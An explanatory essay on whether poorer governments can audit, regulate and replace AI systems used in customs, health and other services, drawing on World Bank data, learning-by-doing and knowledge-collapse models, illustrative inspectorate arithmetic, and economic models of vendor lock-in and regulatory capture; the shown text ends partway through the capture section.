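# Can States Oversee AI That Does Work Their Institutions Never Learned to Do?

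## What it means for a state to oversee AI

Governments use AI for work that officials used to do, and sometimes for work that nobody in the country was doing. A customs service can buy software that estimates whether an importer has understated the price of a shipment. A health ministry can use a program to read medical images in districts that have no specialist to read them. *Substitution* means AI doing a task instead of staff, including staff the government never hired or trained. It can bring a service to people who had none, but it also leaves the government answerable for decisions that its employees may not know how to check.

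*Oversight* means the ability to audit a system, to set and enforce rules for it, and to replace it. That ability depends on both legal powers and *oversight competence*, the knowledge staff need to oversee a system. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a state's formal authority over digital systems from its practical power to inspect, contest and adapt them. They point out that a regulator can order a company to be transparent yet be unable to judge whether the company has complied.

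Rwanda shows that a state can have an AI strategy without a working office to oversee AI. By June 2026 it was the only one of the world's 25 low-income countries with a published national AI strategy, according to the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Yet its Responsible AI Office had still not begun work when the University of Melbourne's Pursuit published *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*. The World Bank thinks governments in general are "prone to deploying AI they cannot govern and sustain", especially in poorer countries, where data are scattered and staff are few.

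### What poorer governments use AI for

Chatbots are a small part of the AI that governments buy. The World Bank used a language model to classify about 6.1 million procurement contracts and identify those for AI. Across all countries, 88.7 per cent of the systems served internal government functions, and only 7.6 per cent used generative AI, which produces text or images. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries mostly buy predictive AI, which forecasts an outcome or assigns a score. Their leading back-office uses are decision support, mapping from satellite and other geographic data, and environmental monitoring with early warning. Kenya's judiciary, for instance, uses an algorithm to suggest mediators for more than 10,000 court cases a year, and court officers make the final assignment.

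These figures are based on 1,640 back-office contracts from the two poorer income groups, compared with more than 11,000 from high-income countries. They also leave out tools that donors gave away or that staff started using on their own.

The bias toward prediction helps oversight a little, because predictions can be checked. A flood forecast, for example, can be compared with what the river did, but only if someone goes to look.

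### What "low capacity" means

A *low-capacity state* is one whose agencies often cannot carry out or enforce what its laws and policies require. Capacity can vary between agencies and does not always follow national wealth, so a poor country can have one excellent agency.

No instrument directly measures a state's ability to oversee AI, so researchers use stand-ins. Some use ratings of government effectiveness and regulatory quality, as the World Bank does when it relates chatbot use to the strength of institutions. Most of the Bank's comparisons sort countries by income, which is a cruder measure. The Bank also sent authorities in 129 economies a survey about their governments' obstacles to using AI, and 60 completed at least one part. The missing governments are plausibly those least able to answer a questionnaire.

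The most relevant measure is a three-stage scale for individual agencies. At the bottom stage, an agency works partly on paper and has limited digital skills and weak oversight. At the middle stage, it has established administrative systems and some capacity to oversee a model. At the top stage, it has data systems that work together and strong legal and technical controls. The World Bank advises agencies at the bottom stage to begin by adopting ready-made AI, for tasks such as drafting documents, processing tax returns and reading medical images. A clerk can check a drafted letter, but checking an AI's reading of a medical image takes a clinician, and the scale does not measure whether the agency employs one.

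### Auditing, regulating and replacing a customs system

In a hypothetical case, an importer declares 2,000 water pumps at $20 each, and the customs service's AI system estimates that they cost $35 each. At a duty of 10 per cent, the importer would owe $3,000 more on that one container at the higher price. The service cannot open every container, so it acts on the system's estimates.

Auditing means finding out how often the system is right and whether officials use it as the law requires. The customs service can do this itself, or a supreme audit institution can. UN DESA's *World Public Sector Report 2025* (2025) describes the latter as a national body that oversees public programmes and the use of public money. Either way, the auditors need *ground truth*, the independently established correct answers they compare with the system's output. To get it, officers take a random sample of declarations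 and work out the real prices from invoices, catalogues and earlier shipments. The sample has to include shipments that the system cleared, because auditors who check only flagged containers can count the false alarms but not the frauds the system missed.

An audit of the system depends heavily on how accurate the officers are. Suppose the question for each shipment is whether the importer understated the price. The system gets 5 per cent of cases wrong, the officers get 10 per cent wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. In a sample of 400, they will disagree on about 56 cases. The officer will be wrong in 38 of those and the system in 18. In two more cases both will be wrong, and nobody will notice because they agree. An auditor who treats the officers' answers as the truth will report an error rate of 14 per cent for a system whose real rate is 5. If the officers were much worse than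 that, the audit would reveal very little about the system's accuracy.

Regulating means writing rules and enforcing them. The customs authority might give importers a right to contest a valuation, require the supplier to announce every change to the model, and suspend the system if errors pass a set limit. That limit works only if audits measure errors reliably. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked for an identified person with authority, competence, time, independence and the power to stop a system, according to remarks quoted by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. A statute can grant authority and the power to stop a system, but competence and time depend on the staffing budget.

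Replacing an AI system means moving to another supplier or back to human officers. *Switching cost* is the one-off cost of such a move, including data transfer, retraining and a period of running two systems at once. *Vendor lock-in* means that leaving a supplier costs more than staying with a worse or more expensive one. The World Bank recommends contracts that guarantee data portability and a right to exit. Those clauses help with moving files, but not with the months when the old system is off, the new one is unproven, and someone still has to do work such as pricing pumps.

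The three abilities reinforce each other. A supplier has more reason to obey a rule if the customs service can credibly leave the supplier, and the service has more reason to leave if an audit has shown that the system is bad. An *informed customer* is an organisation that buys technical work and keeps enough expertise to specify and judge it. The World Bank argues that governments need people who understand the workflow and can evaluate a vendor's claims, and rarely need people who can train models. That seems right, but in customs, judging a claim about valuation accuracy requires knowing what pumps cost as well as understanding the software.

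A service that lacks this knowledge tends to ask the supplier for it. This can lead to *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates because of money, careers or dependence on their information. Dependence on information can cause capture even when officials act in good faith, if they know the system only through the supplier's reports.

### Three starting points

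How much AI threatens oversight depends on what the agency could do on the day the system arrived.

Some agencies already have the skill to do the work they give to AI. A customs service with many experienced valuation officers can audit a new system in its first week and can fall back on those officers if the supplier fails. The risk for such an agency is *skill loss*, the decline of an ability that people once had and no longer practise. Skill loss happens gradually, and managers can see it coming if they look.

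Other agencies are still building the skill when the AI system arrives, with a training school, a few senior officers and a cohort of recruits. The danger for them is *skill never acquired*, meaning that people do not develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it. Whether this happens depends largely on routine administrative choices, such as whether recruits still value shipments by hand before they see the system's figure.

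In the third group, the government buys the system because it has no officers who can do the work and does not plan to train any. It has no ground truth of its own, and nobody can take over when the system is switched off, so it must rely on others for oversight. One way is *regulatory reliance*, in which a regulator uses another authority's assessment while remaining responsible for its own decision. An older version in customs is *pre-shipment inspection*, in which an importing government hires private firms to check the price, quantity and type of goods before export. The government must still judge whoever does the checking.

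A state's starting point depends on the task, so one state can be at all three. The World Bank singles out tax authorities in poorer countries as capable adopters of AI, but the global shortage of radiologists is worst in those same countries. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians per 10,000 people in 2019, compared with 16.7 worldwide.

### Four views of the danger

Some people think substitution stops expertise from forming at all. In industry, for example, AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* credits the rise of South Korea, Japan, China and Taiwan to manufacturing that gave huge unskilled workforces capital, technology and decades of learning by doing. The worry for government is that officers learn to value goods by doing it, badly at first, under someone who corrects them. If a service automates the junior work, it will have no senior valuers fifteen years later and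 will be unable to hire them quickly at any budget. This argument relies on an analogy between factories and ministries, and it depends mostly on the assumption that checking a valuation takes much the same skill as making one.

The Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments on technology, is far more hopeful. Its *Delivering AI Impact* (2026) argues that low-income and middle-income countries have "fewer entrenched platforms and legacy processes to unwind", so they can design services for AI from the start and leapfrog slower systems. Its precedent is the late nineteenth century, when Germany and Japan caught up by adopting proven technology and reorganising the state around it, without having led the first wave of invention. Both countries also invested heavily in skills. The institute's argument is conditional on governments building the capacity to test and withdraw AI, and writing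 skills transfer and exit into contracts with suppliers. In customs, legacy processes are also partly how older officers teach younger ones, so a country that skips the processes may skip the teaching as well.

A third group holds that AI strengthens institutions but cannot replace missing foundations, which for the World Bank include electricity, schooling, usable data and working institutions. The IGC, a research centre that works on growth in developing countries, focuses on how institutions absorb tools, and warns that AI without standards or appeals can magnify dysfunction. Aneja, Gupta and John, in *Exploring the Potential of AI to Usher in a New Governance Paradigm*, add that digitisation in some Asian and Pacific countries has made secrecy and top-down control look modern. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western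 Contexts*, cite earlier research on technology and development which found that tools tend to amplify existing capacity and intent. From their own 17 interviews about eight deployments in seven countries, they conclude that skilled people mattered more to safe results than technical expertise alone.

There is decent evidence that AI amplifies existing strengths. When small businesses in Kenya received an AI adviser, only those already doing well gained from it. There is also some evidence against this. In Bangladesh, which has a shortage of specialists, AI-generated medical imaging raised the number of patients screened per day for a complication of diabetes by nearly 40 per cent. The World Bank reports both examples, but they concern getting work done, not whether anyone could tell when the tool was wrong.

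The last view is that oversight is missing because nobody requires it or pays for it. The Eticas Foundation, which builds tools for auditing AI, comes close to this view. It describes rights eroding in technical specifications "without competent oversight" and wants audits to give developers incentives to do better. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) lists sustainable public and private funding among the things developing countries need before they can test and certify AI. ICTworks, a blog on technology in development, points to Mexico, which closed its independent transparency and data protection authority in 2024 while continuing to pursue digital government.

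The Dutch case suggests that a state needs more than skilled officials to oversee AI. The Netherlands did not lack trained officials, yet between 2015 and 2019 an automated system at its tax administration wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people for welfare fraud. A parliamentary inquiry blamed systemic bias and the system's opacity, and the cabinet resigned in 2021.

The views differ most on the customs service that never trained a valuer. If officers cannot develop expertise while AI does the work, a new audit law and a generous budget will produce auditors who sign what the supplier sends them. If the problem is a lack of demand and money, the same law and budget should produce real audits within a few years. Those who stress foundations would ask how well the service enforced its rules before the AI came. The leapfrog view implies that a well-drafted contract and good data can replace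 much of the work that a generation of officers did elsewhere.

### Why the evidence has to come from comparisons

Suppose the customs service buys the system and revenue rises by 15 per cent. The cause may instead be growth in trade or a new minister who frightened the smugglers. To measure the system's effect, researchers need to know the *counterfactual*, which is what revenue would have been without the system. Nobody can observe that, so they approximate it by comparing the service with something similar that did not get the system.

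The World Bank reports that farmers who used an AI crop adviser in several African countries had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who did not. But the farmers chose to sign up, and people who sign up may be better managers or have more money for fertiliser. Governments also choose whether to buy AI, so the early buyers may differ from the rest in the very capacity under study.

How well a method appears to work can also depend on what it is compared with. Togo used mobile phone records to find poor people for emergency cash, and the method missed fewer of them than a weak alternative, targeting by area. In Bangladesh, researchers compared a similar method with a stronger alternative, a survey of household assets, using visits to 5,000 homes to measure consumption and identify the poor. Phone records found 32 per cent of the poor households, the asset survey found 52 per cent, and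 random selection would have found 21 per cent. Other differences between the two countries may also have affected the results.

Any judgment about oversight also depends on what would happen without AI. A customs service with trained officers could rely on them instead, but in a service that was never going to train any, the alternative may be that nobody checks prices at all. An unaudited system could easily improve on that and still leave the state in a worse position than if it had trained people first.

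No study has compared states that adopted AI before training staff with similar states that trained staff first, and tested which could audit, regulate and replace the system, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers can use theory to decide where to look. Skill experiments compare people who work with and without AI, then test both groups unaided. They show what happens to individuals over weeks or months, but not to agencies over decades. Field trials give a digital tool to some offices or workers but not others, often at random, and most measure service rather than oversight. The histories of contracting out inspection and engineering, and of regulating technology made abroad, cover a long enough period. But neither was randomised, and a foreign contractor can explain its reasoning in a way that a scoring model may not. Case reports of vendor-run government systems show how governments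 lose control, but reporters tend to pick the cases where they did. Surveys and counts show how common audits are, but not why.

Accuracy tests, the most familiar kind of evidence, compare a system's output with ground truth, but a system that is accurate in one place may be inaccurate in another. An AI tool for clinicians in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was built on data from high-income countries and reproduced their medical practices. *Local validation*, testing a system on data from the place where it will be used, addresses this problem but is rare. The World Bank counted 9,762 studies of AI in digital health. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and providers in a low-resource setting, and 17 of those could show that the tool caused any change in health, quality of care or efficiency.

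## Theories of how doing the work teaches people to check it

Local validation needs officers who can work out the right answers themselves. Several theories in economics and management support the worry that officers gain this ability largely by doing the work. Most of these theories are about factories and firms, so applying them to a customs service takes some care.

### Learning by doing

*Learning by doing* means getting better at a task as a by-product of doing it. Kenneth Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962) brought the idea into the theory of economic growth. Growth economists of the time treated technical progress as something that happened with time. Arrow wanted a cause that governments could influence, and he proposed experience. He was struck by an engineer's finding that the hours of labour needed to build the Nth airframe fell in proportion to N^(−1/3).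 On that curve, the eighth airframe would take half as many hours as the first, and the thousandth a tenth.

Hendel and Spiegel (2013), in *Tweaking and the Horndal effect*, followed a steel mill that doubled its output over almost 12 years while making the same product with much the same equipment. Investment and an incentive plan explained some of the gain, but a large part remained, which they think came from workers experimenting with small changes.

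Factory evidence of this kind is weaker than it looks, because lower costs let a firm sell more, so falling costs may have caused output to rise rather than the reverse. It also measures production costs, not skill at checking, and a worker who builds airframes faster may or may not be better at spotting a defective one.

According to Geanakoplos in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Arrow also concluded from psychology that people learn by solving new problems and learn little from repeating old ones. If so, what officers learn depends on which cases the AI takes. An officer who has valued 3,000 shipments of the same pump will learn almost nothing from the next one, and she may learn faster if the AI leaves her only the unusual shipments. Recruits, however, may need the routine cases. Harlow's experiments in the 1950s suggested that when learners stop practising one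 type of problem before they have mastered it, little of what they learned carries over to the next. An AI system that clears the routine cases could therefore help senior officers learn while leaving recruits with no cases they are ready to handle.

Experience also fades. *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, found that past experience explained a firm's costs only if it was assumed to lose value over time, and that only part of that experience carried over from one generation of aircraft to the next.

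### Absorptive capacity

*Absorptive capacity* is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that this ability depends mostly on what the organisation already knows about the subject. Firms build that knowledge as a by-product of their own research and manufacturing. Part of their evidence comes from studies of individuals. For example, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

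This idea is closer to oversight than the learning curve is, because it concerns judging what others have made. A customs service that values goods should be better at judging a valuation system, just as a firm that makes steel should be better at judging a new way to make it.

Cohen and Levinthal accept that firms can also build absorptive capacity directly, by sending staff for advanced technical training. They are more doubtful about buying it, because much of the useful knowledge concerns the organisation's own needs and routines, which newcomers take a long time to learn. Hiring one expert to explain outside knowledge is not enough either if colleagues lack the background to understand the explanation. A customs service that hires a data scientist still needs valuers who can tell her that the model's price for a diesel pump looks like the price of an electric one.

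Cohen and Levinthal's most worrying idea for a government is "lockout". A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back into it, because it no longer notices the signs that it should invest and because each later step costs more without the earlier knowledge. Similarly, the director of a customs service that never had valuers may not know what she lacks, so she does not ask the finance ministry for money to train them. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, the lack of demand that some people blame for weak oversight can come from a lack of skill.

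One exception to the theory is that an organisation's own work in a field adds little to its ability to use outside knowledge when that knowledge is easy to understand. Flood forecasts are an example, since anyone with a river gauge can check one. Valuations of pumps are harder to check, and readings of chest X-rays are harder still.

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works, applies absorptive capacity to states and their AI. It distinguishes owning AI resources, such as a domestic model or a data centre, from being able to revise a decision about them. A ministry may host a system in its own country and still be unable to evaluate it without the supplier. Indicators published by the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank mostly cover resources, and Tran found that they largely do not measure correction or exit.

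### Knowledge collapse

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a mathematical model in which good advice from AI can destroy a community's shared knowledge. Their examples are investment and medicine, but the model also fits a customs officer's work well.

To value a shipment, the officer needs general knowledge, such as what each grade of pump costs and how importers disguise prices. She also needs to know about the particular shipment, but in the model this is useless without the general knowledge. Studying the shipment teaches her about it and adds a little general knowledge that her colleagues and successors can use. She is rewarded only for valuing her own shipment correctly, so her contribution to general knowledge is a side effect.

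If an AI system advises her on each shipment, she sensibly studies less, and her valuations may well improve. But she also adds less to the shared general knowledge, which is always going out of date because prices and frauds change. With less shared knowledge, studying a shipment is less useful, so the next group of officers studies even less.

If X is the stock, measured by how precisely it pins down the truth, then next year's stock follows the rule

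1 / X(next year) = 1 / (X + λE) + S

where E is everyone's total effort, λ is the general knowledge that a unit of effort yields, and S is how much the world changes in a year. In the basic model, better AI affects the stock only by lowering E.

Whether the stock can fall to zero depends on the *elasticity* of effort, meaning how sharply people cut back on learning when its benefit falls. The critical value is 4, at which a 10 per cent fall in the benefit cuts effort by about a third. This value comes from what happens when the stock, X, is already tiny. Each year, change in the world erodes the stock by an amount proportional to X squared. The benefit of learning is proportional to the square root of X, so effort is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that power is greater than 2, so as X shrinks, effort shrinks faster than the losses it must replace,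 and the stock falls to zero. Acemoglu and his co-authors call this *knowledge collapse*.

If the elasticity is below 4, the stock of general knowledge settles at a positive level, but a more accurate AI makes that level lower. People can still gain from moderately accurate AI, because the better advice outweighs the lost knowledge, but past some point each improvement in accuracy leaves them worse off in the long run. If auditors rely on general knowledge to judge the AI's advice, they become less competent from the first improvement in the AI, even without a collapse and while the service may still be getting better.

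If the elasticity is above 4, a community keeps its knowledge only if its starting stock is above a tipping point. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, until at some accuracy no starting stock is large enough. So the same system could cause a country with few experienced officers to lose its knowledge while a country with many keeps it. Sharing knowledge more widely lowers the tipping point, which is a reason for small customs services to pool what they know. The gain is modest, though, because the highest AI accuracy at which a community can keep its knowledge rises only with the logarithm of the number of people who share.

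The model is purely theoretical, and a critique, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends. The closest real-world parallel is a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the decline in activity there to people asking AI instead. The fall in sharing does not show that programmers know less.

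The critique also rejects the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. When Acemoglu and his co-authors drop that assumption, the shared stock of knowledge no longer falls to zero, but better advice still lowers it. A valuation system could learn a great deal about prices from millions of declarations, but for oversight it matters who holds that knowledge. The whole community can use the shared stock in the model, whereas an auditor may not have access to the prices in a supplier's system.

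A single worldwide system could also miss local knowledge. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing specialised local systems with one global system makes people's learning worse in at least one respect. In customs, people could plausibly learn less about the prices of goods that only a few neighbouring countries trade.

### Three inspectorates, with and without AI

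A simpler model shows how the same AI system can affect oversight differently in different states. The numbers are invented. Each year an inspectorate keeps 85 per cent of its competent inspectors and loses the rest to retirement, other jobs or lack of practice. It gains new entrants, whom it trains on real cases. So

inspectors next year = 0.85 × inspectors this year + entrants

The number of competent inspectors settles where entrants equal losses, at the number of entrants divided by 0.15. Auditing the AI requires 20 competent inspectors. The AI handles 80 per cent of the cases, and the number of entrants falls by the same proportion.

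| State | Inspectors now | Entrants a year, without AI | Settles at, without AI | Entrants a year, with AI | Settles at, with AI | Ability to audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 12 | 80 | 2.4 | 16 | Lost in year 18 |
| Growing | 5 | 4.5 | 30 | 0.9 | 6 | Would have come in year 6, now never comes |
| Stagnant | 5 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.3 | 2 | Never comes either way |

The strong state gets little warning. Five years after adopting the system it still has 44 inspectors, more than twice the 20 it needs, and a review would find nothing wrong. It has 29 after ten years and is barely above 20 in year 17. If inspectors also lose their skills faster because they see fewer cases, so that the yearly loss is 20 per cent instead of 15, the state loses its ability to audit in year 10.

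The growing state does not appear to lose anything, because its number of inspectors rises slightly, from five towards six, and no official can point to a skill that has gone. The loss is visible only in comparison with the 30 inspectors it would otherwise have had.

A state needs three entrants a year to keep 20 inspectors, because 15 per cent of 20 is three. The strong state could therefore give the AI three-quarters of its cases and still audit. The growing state could give it less than a third, and the stagnant state could not train enough people even if it kept every case.

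The result for the strong state depends heavily on how many inspectors an audit needs. The state's number of inspectors settles at 16, so if an audit needed only 15, the state would never lose the ability to do one. The growing state's result is much less sensitive to that number, because it holds for any requirement between 6 and 30.

### Whether checking takes practice in doing

Two of the model's assumptions are not quite true: that only competent inspectors can audit, and that people can become competent inspectors only by working on real cases.

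Some checks need diligence more than expertise. If a customs declaration lists pumps and the container holds televisions, any honest officer who opens it can find the error. Checking a price takes knowledge of the market. Deciding where to look takes more expertise, because the auditor has to guess which frauds the system has never encountered, and people are least likely to learn that part of the job from a manual. So practice probably matters least for confirming single answers and most for designing the audit.

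Officers can also practise without a live caseload. A training school can use old shipments whose true price is already known, and some regulators judge technology that no firm in their country makes. Audits also provide practice. A service that works out the true price of 400 random shipments a year gives its officers 400 real cases, including new kinds of fraud if the sample is drawn honestly. But the service needs people who can already do the first audit. Without them, its officers would be learning from their own mistakes with nobody to point them out. Experiments that test people's skills with and without AI can settle part of this, although most of the relevant learning takes years.

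### Whether training has to shrink with the caseload

In the model, fewer people enter because there are fewer cases for them to work on. An agency could keep taking recruits anyway, because a recruit can value a case by hand before the AI values the same one. The only costs would then be salaries and supervisors' time. If the growing state kept four entrants a year instead of 4.5, it would still reach 20 inspectors, in year 8.

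AI might even speed up training. If five overworked officers spend all day clearing containers, they have no time to teach. If AI takes most of the cases and the officers use the time to raise intake from 4.5 to six recruits a year, the state reaches 20 inspectors in year 4. This helps only if training was limited by teachers' time, rather than by a lack of suitable cases or money.

Agencies may well cut training anyway, because governments often buy the system to save on staff. The benefits of paying for recruits also come years later, under a different minister, much as the officer in the knowledge-collapse model gets no reward for what she teaches others. Acemoglu and his co-authors also cite a model by Enrique Ide (2025) in which firms that automate entry-level tasks damage long-run growth because novices no longer learn from experts.

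Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the knowledge-collapse model for leaving out the older generation. Each group in the model makes its choice and disappears, so no elders remain to pass on knowledge. The objection is fair for the strong state, whose 80 inspectors could teach for many years. It is weaker for a state with five inspectors, and in either state elders can't help if they have nobody to teach.

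Rules can keep training going when incentives would not. Acemoglu and his co-authors note that minimum years of medical training require a minimum amount of learning, which makes effort less responsive to incentives and a collapse of knowledge less likely. When collapse is a real danger, the best policy they find is to withhold AI advice until knowledge has recovered, then permanently limit its accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls their remedy politically infeasible, and a government does seem unlikely to deliberately make everyone's AI worse. A customs service could do something similar on a small scale, without a new law, by hiding the system's figure from recruits for their first two years.

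### Whether the skill would have come anyway

The argument that AI stops expertise from forming holds only where expertise would otherwise have formed. The *counterfactual objection* is that in many states it would not have. If these stagnant states are typical, AI takes away very little oversight and gives citizens a service they would otherwise have gone without.

The evidence on state capability gives the objection a lot of support. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2016), in *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation*, combined three international ratings into a scale from 0 to 10, with Somalia typically at the bottom and Singapore at the top. Of the 102 developing countries they counted, 49 had weak or very weak capability in 2012, and capability had been falling since 1996 in 36 of those 49. If the other 13 kept improving at the same pace, only three would reach 6.5,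 roughly Uruguay's level, by the end of the century. Bangladesh, gaining about a hundredth of a point a year, would need 244 years to get there. They stress that this is arithmetic, not a forecast, but it gives little reason to expect a corps of inspectors by year 6.

In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) try to explain how states stay for so long in a *capability trap*, where they keep reforming but hardly get better at carrying anything out. One way into the trap is *isomorphic mimicry*, copying the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere without their function. An agency can win approval and money by looking like those institutions, so its leaders have little reason to risk working differently. In the Solomon Islands, foreign assistance paid for a modern courthouse that hosted proceedings twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases grew. In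 India, surveys of rural schools put teacher absence at 48 per cent in 1996, and preliminary results from 2008 showed the same rate after a national programme of new money, buildings and training.

The other way into the trap is *premature load bearing*, which means giving an organisation tasks that are too hard for it too soon, so that it breaks down. Substitution could ease this. A service with five valuers and 50,000 shipments a year has more work than it can do, and an AI system takes most of that work away. But the government then asks the same five people to audit a statistical model, which may be harder than the work they have given up. The service could easily meet that demand by mimicry, with an AI office, a register of algorithms and a signed audit report.

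A good rule does not protect a state from this. Andrews and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers mailed ten letters with false addresses to each of 159 countries. An international convention requires all of them to return such letters within 30 days. Finland and Uruguay returned every letter within 90 days, while 25 other countries, including Egypt and Ghana, returned none in that time.

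The counterfactual objection is much weaker for a single agency than for a country. The ratings cover corruption, the rule of law and the general quality of public services, but not the number of customs valuers or radiologists. One of the three is also relative, so a country that improves as fast as everyone else appears to stand still. Andrews and his co-authors themselves say that agencies within one country differ enormously. India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014, while its schools were in the state the surveys describe. A government that buys AI for customs may well be doing it in its best agency, and an agency with a training school and a growing staff resembles the growing state in the model even if the rest of the country is not improving. National averages therefore cannot justify substitution in such an agency. The agency's own record of recruits and departures over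 the previous ten years would be far more informative.

Even the stagnant state may lose something by handing over its work. In a later book on how governments can get out of capability traps, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock propose that officials work on their own problems step by step, trying solutions and adjusting them, so that the whole organisation learns by doing. If they are right, an agency that hands its problems to a supplier also gives up the practice through which it might have improved. After decades without improvement, though, the chance of that is small, and it has to be weighed against a service that people can use now.

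## Economic models of vendor lock-in and regulatory capture

Handing work to a supplier also changes an agency's bargaining position. Several companies may compete for the first contract, but a few years later the winner holds the agency's records and provides most of what the agency's staff know about the system's accuracy. Economists use models of switching costs to analyse how hard it is to leave a supplier, and models of regulatory capture to analyse the power a company gets from knowing more than its overseer.

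### What it costs to leave

Suppose a customs service pays $10 million a year for its valuation system and will need one for five more years. A rival offers an equally good system for $7 million a year, so leaving would save $15 million, ignoring interest. If switching costs $12 million, the service should leave, because it would end up $3 million better off.

Now suppose the supplier refuses to export the logs and settings, which record officers' past corrections and the thresholds they chose for each port. The rival's system would have to start without them, and the switching cost rises to $20 million. The service now stays, although it is overpaying by $3 million a year. The supplier can even raise its price, because the service will put up with anything up to

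highest price = rival's price + switching cost ÷ years of use

which is 7 + 20 ÷ 5, or $11 million a year. With exportable logs the limit would be $9.4 million, and the supplier would have to cut its price to keep the customer. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, give the same rule in their simplest model, where a supplier with a locked-in customer charges just under the rival's cost plus the cost of switching.

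The supplier can also use this advantage to do worse work. At $10 million a year, staying costs the service $50 million over five years, while leaving costs $55 million. Leaving is therefore worthwhile only if the supplier's errors lose the service more than $1 million a year in duty, and a supplier that knows this can ignore threats to leave over smaller failures.

The result depends heavily on how far ahead the service looks. Over ten years, the rival's lower price would save $30 million, more than the $20 million cost of switching. A finance ministry that plans only to the next election will overestimate how locked in it is, provided that the rival does not raise its price after the switch.

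A service with trained officers can take the work back from its vendor, which limits what the vendor can charge. If doing the work in-house would cost $9 million a year plus $3 million to restart, the total over five years would be $48 million. The vendor could then charge no more than $9.6 million a year, even if it kept the logs. A service that never trained valuers has no such limit on the price, so it pays more and also lacks the skill to audit the work.

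Some direct evidence of vendor lock-in comes from government. According to Farrell and Klemperer, a study of US federal agencies that bought mainframe computers in the 1970s found that they tended to buy again from the same vendor, even after accounting for other reasons the two might suit each other. Farrell and Klemperer add that this study and others like it assume that customers don't consider how today's choice will affect them later.

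### Why the first contract is often cheap

Companies compete to get locked-in customers because they are valuable. Suppose the service needs the system for two five-year contracts, and any supplier would spend $35 million per contract to provide it. With a switching cost of $20 million, the winner of the first contract can charge almost $55 million for the second. Competition for the first contract therefore drives its price down to $15 million. Over ten years the service pays $70 million, which is what the system costs to provide, so lock-in has not raised its total spending. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains followed by ripoffs" and say the low first price is not predatory.

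They also think things rarely work out so well. When the price starts low and ends high, customers buy too much early on and too little later. The early discount also requires several bidders. *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, points out that many poorer countries have thin markets. With a single bidder, a government pays the high later price without the early discount. Even with several bidders, the discount may benefit a donor who paid for the pilot, or a minister who leaves office before the price rises.

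The World Bank warns that lock-in can begin before there is any contract. During a cheap pilot or a donor-funded trial, the system accumulates logs, settings and connections to other software, so the vendor has effectively won by the time the government holds a tender. The Bank therefore wants procurement rules to cover pilots. In Techpoint Africa's *Who controls AI systems once governments adopt them?*, policy strategist Arthur Sidney argues that African governments can best set conditions during procurement, because workflows have not yet formed around the system.

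### Hold-up

The economist Oliver Williamson called the change from many bidders to one entrenched supplier the "fundamental transformation". It creates a risk of *hold-up*, in which one side invests in something that is worth little outside the relationship and the other side then demands better terms. Parties that expect hold-up invest less. A customs service might refuse to convert ten years of declarations into a vendor's proprietary format, even though the vendor's system would work better with that data.

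Suppliers also have reason to fear hold-up. In electricity and water, the company is usually the victim because it cannot move its power lines or pipes when the government cuts the tariff. An AI vendor has less to lose because it can sell the same software elsewhere, but its work on local prices and languages may be worth little abroad. The vendor will probably do less of that work if it doubts it will be paid.

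Governments and companies each have reason to fear that the other will reopen a contract. Wren-Lewis (2010), in *Regulation of Utilities in Developing Countries*, cites research on Latin American infrastructure concessions between 1985 and 2000, which found that more than 40 per cent of those outside telecoms were renegotiated. Governments asked for most of the renegotiations, and companies for about a third.

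### Capture by money

Economists usually trace the theory of regulatory capture to George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. Stigler rejected the idea that governments regulate purely to correct market failures. He argued that, as a rule, industries obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a few firms with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who would each gain very little.

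*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulated firm, an agency that investigates it, and a legislature that depends on the agency's reports. The firm profits from what the regulator does not know, so it will pay to keep that hidden.

This simplified version uses invented numbers. Running the valuation system costs the vendor either $5 million or $8 million a year, and only the vendor knows which. The ministry cannot do without the system, so it offers $8 million. If the vendor's costs are low, it keeps an extra $3 million a year, which economists call an *information rent*. An auditor sometimes discovers the true cost. She cannot fake evidence, but she can hide it by reporting that she found nothing. A low-cost vendor would pay her up to $3 million to do this. If secrecy and legal risk use up a third of any bribe, a $3 million bribe is worth $2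 million to her.

The ministry can outbid the vendor's bribe by paying the auditor $2 million whenever she proves that the cost is low, and it still saves $1 million. But if half of all auditors would tell the truth without a reward, offering none saves $3 million half the time, or $1.5 million on average. On these figures the ministry does better to tolerate some corruption. Wren-Lewis reaches the same conclusion for countries where bribes are easy to hide, because a reward large enough to beat the bribe becomes too expensive.

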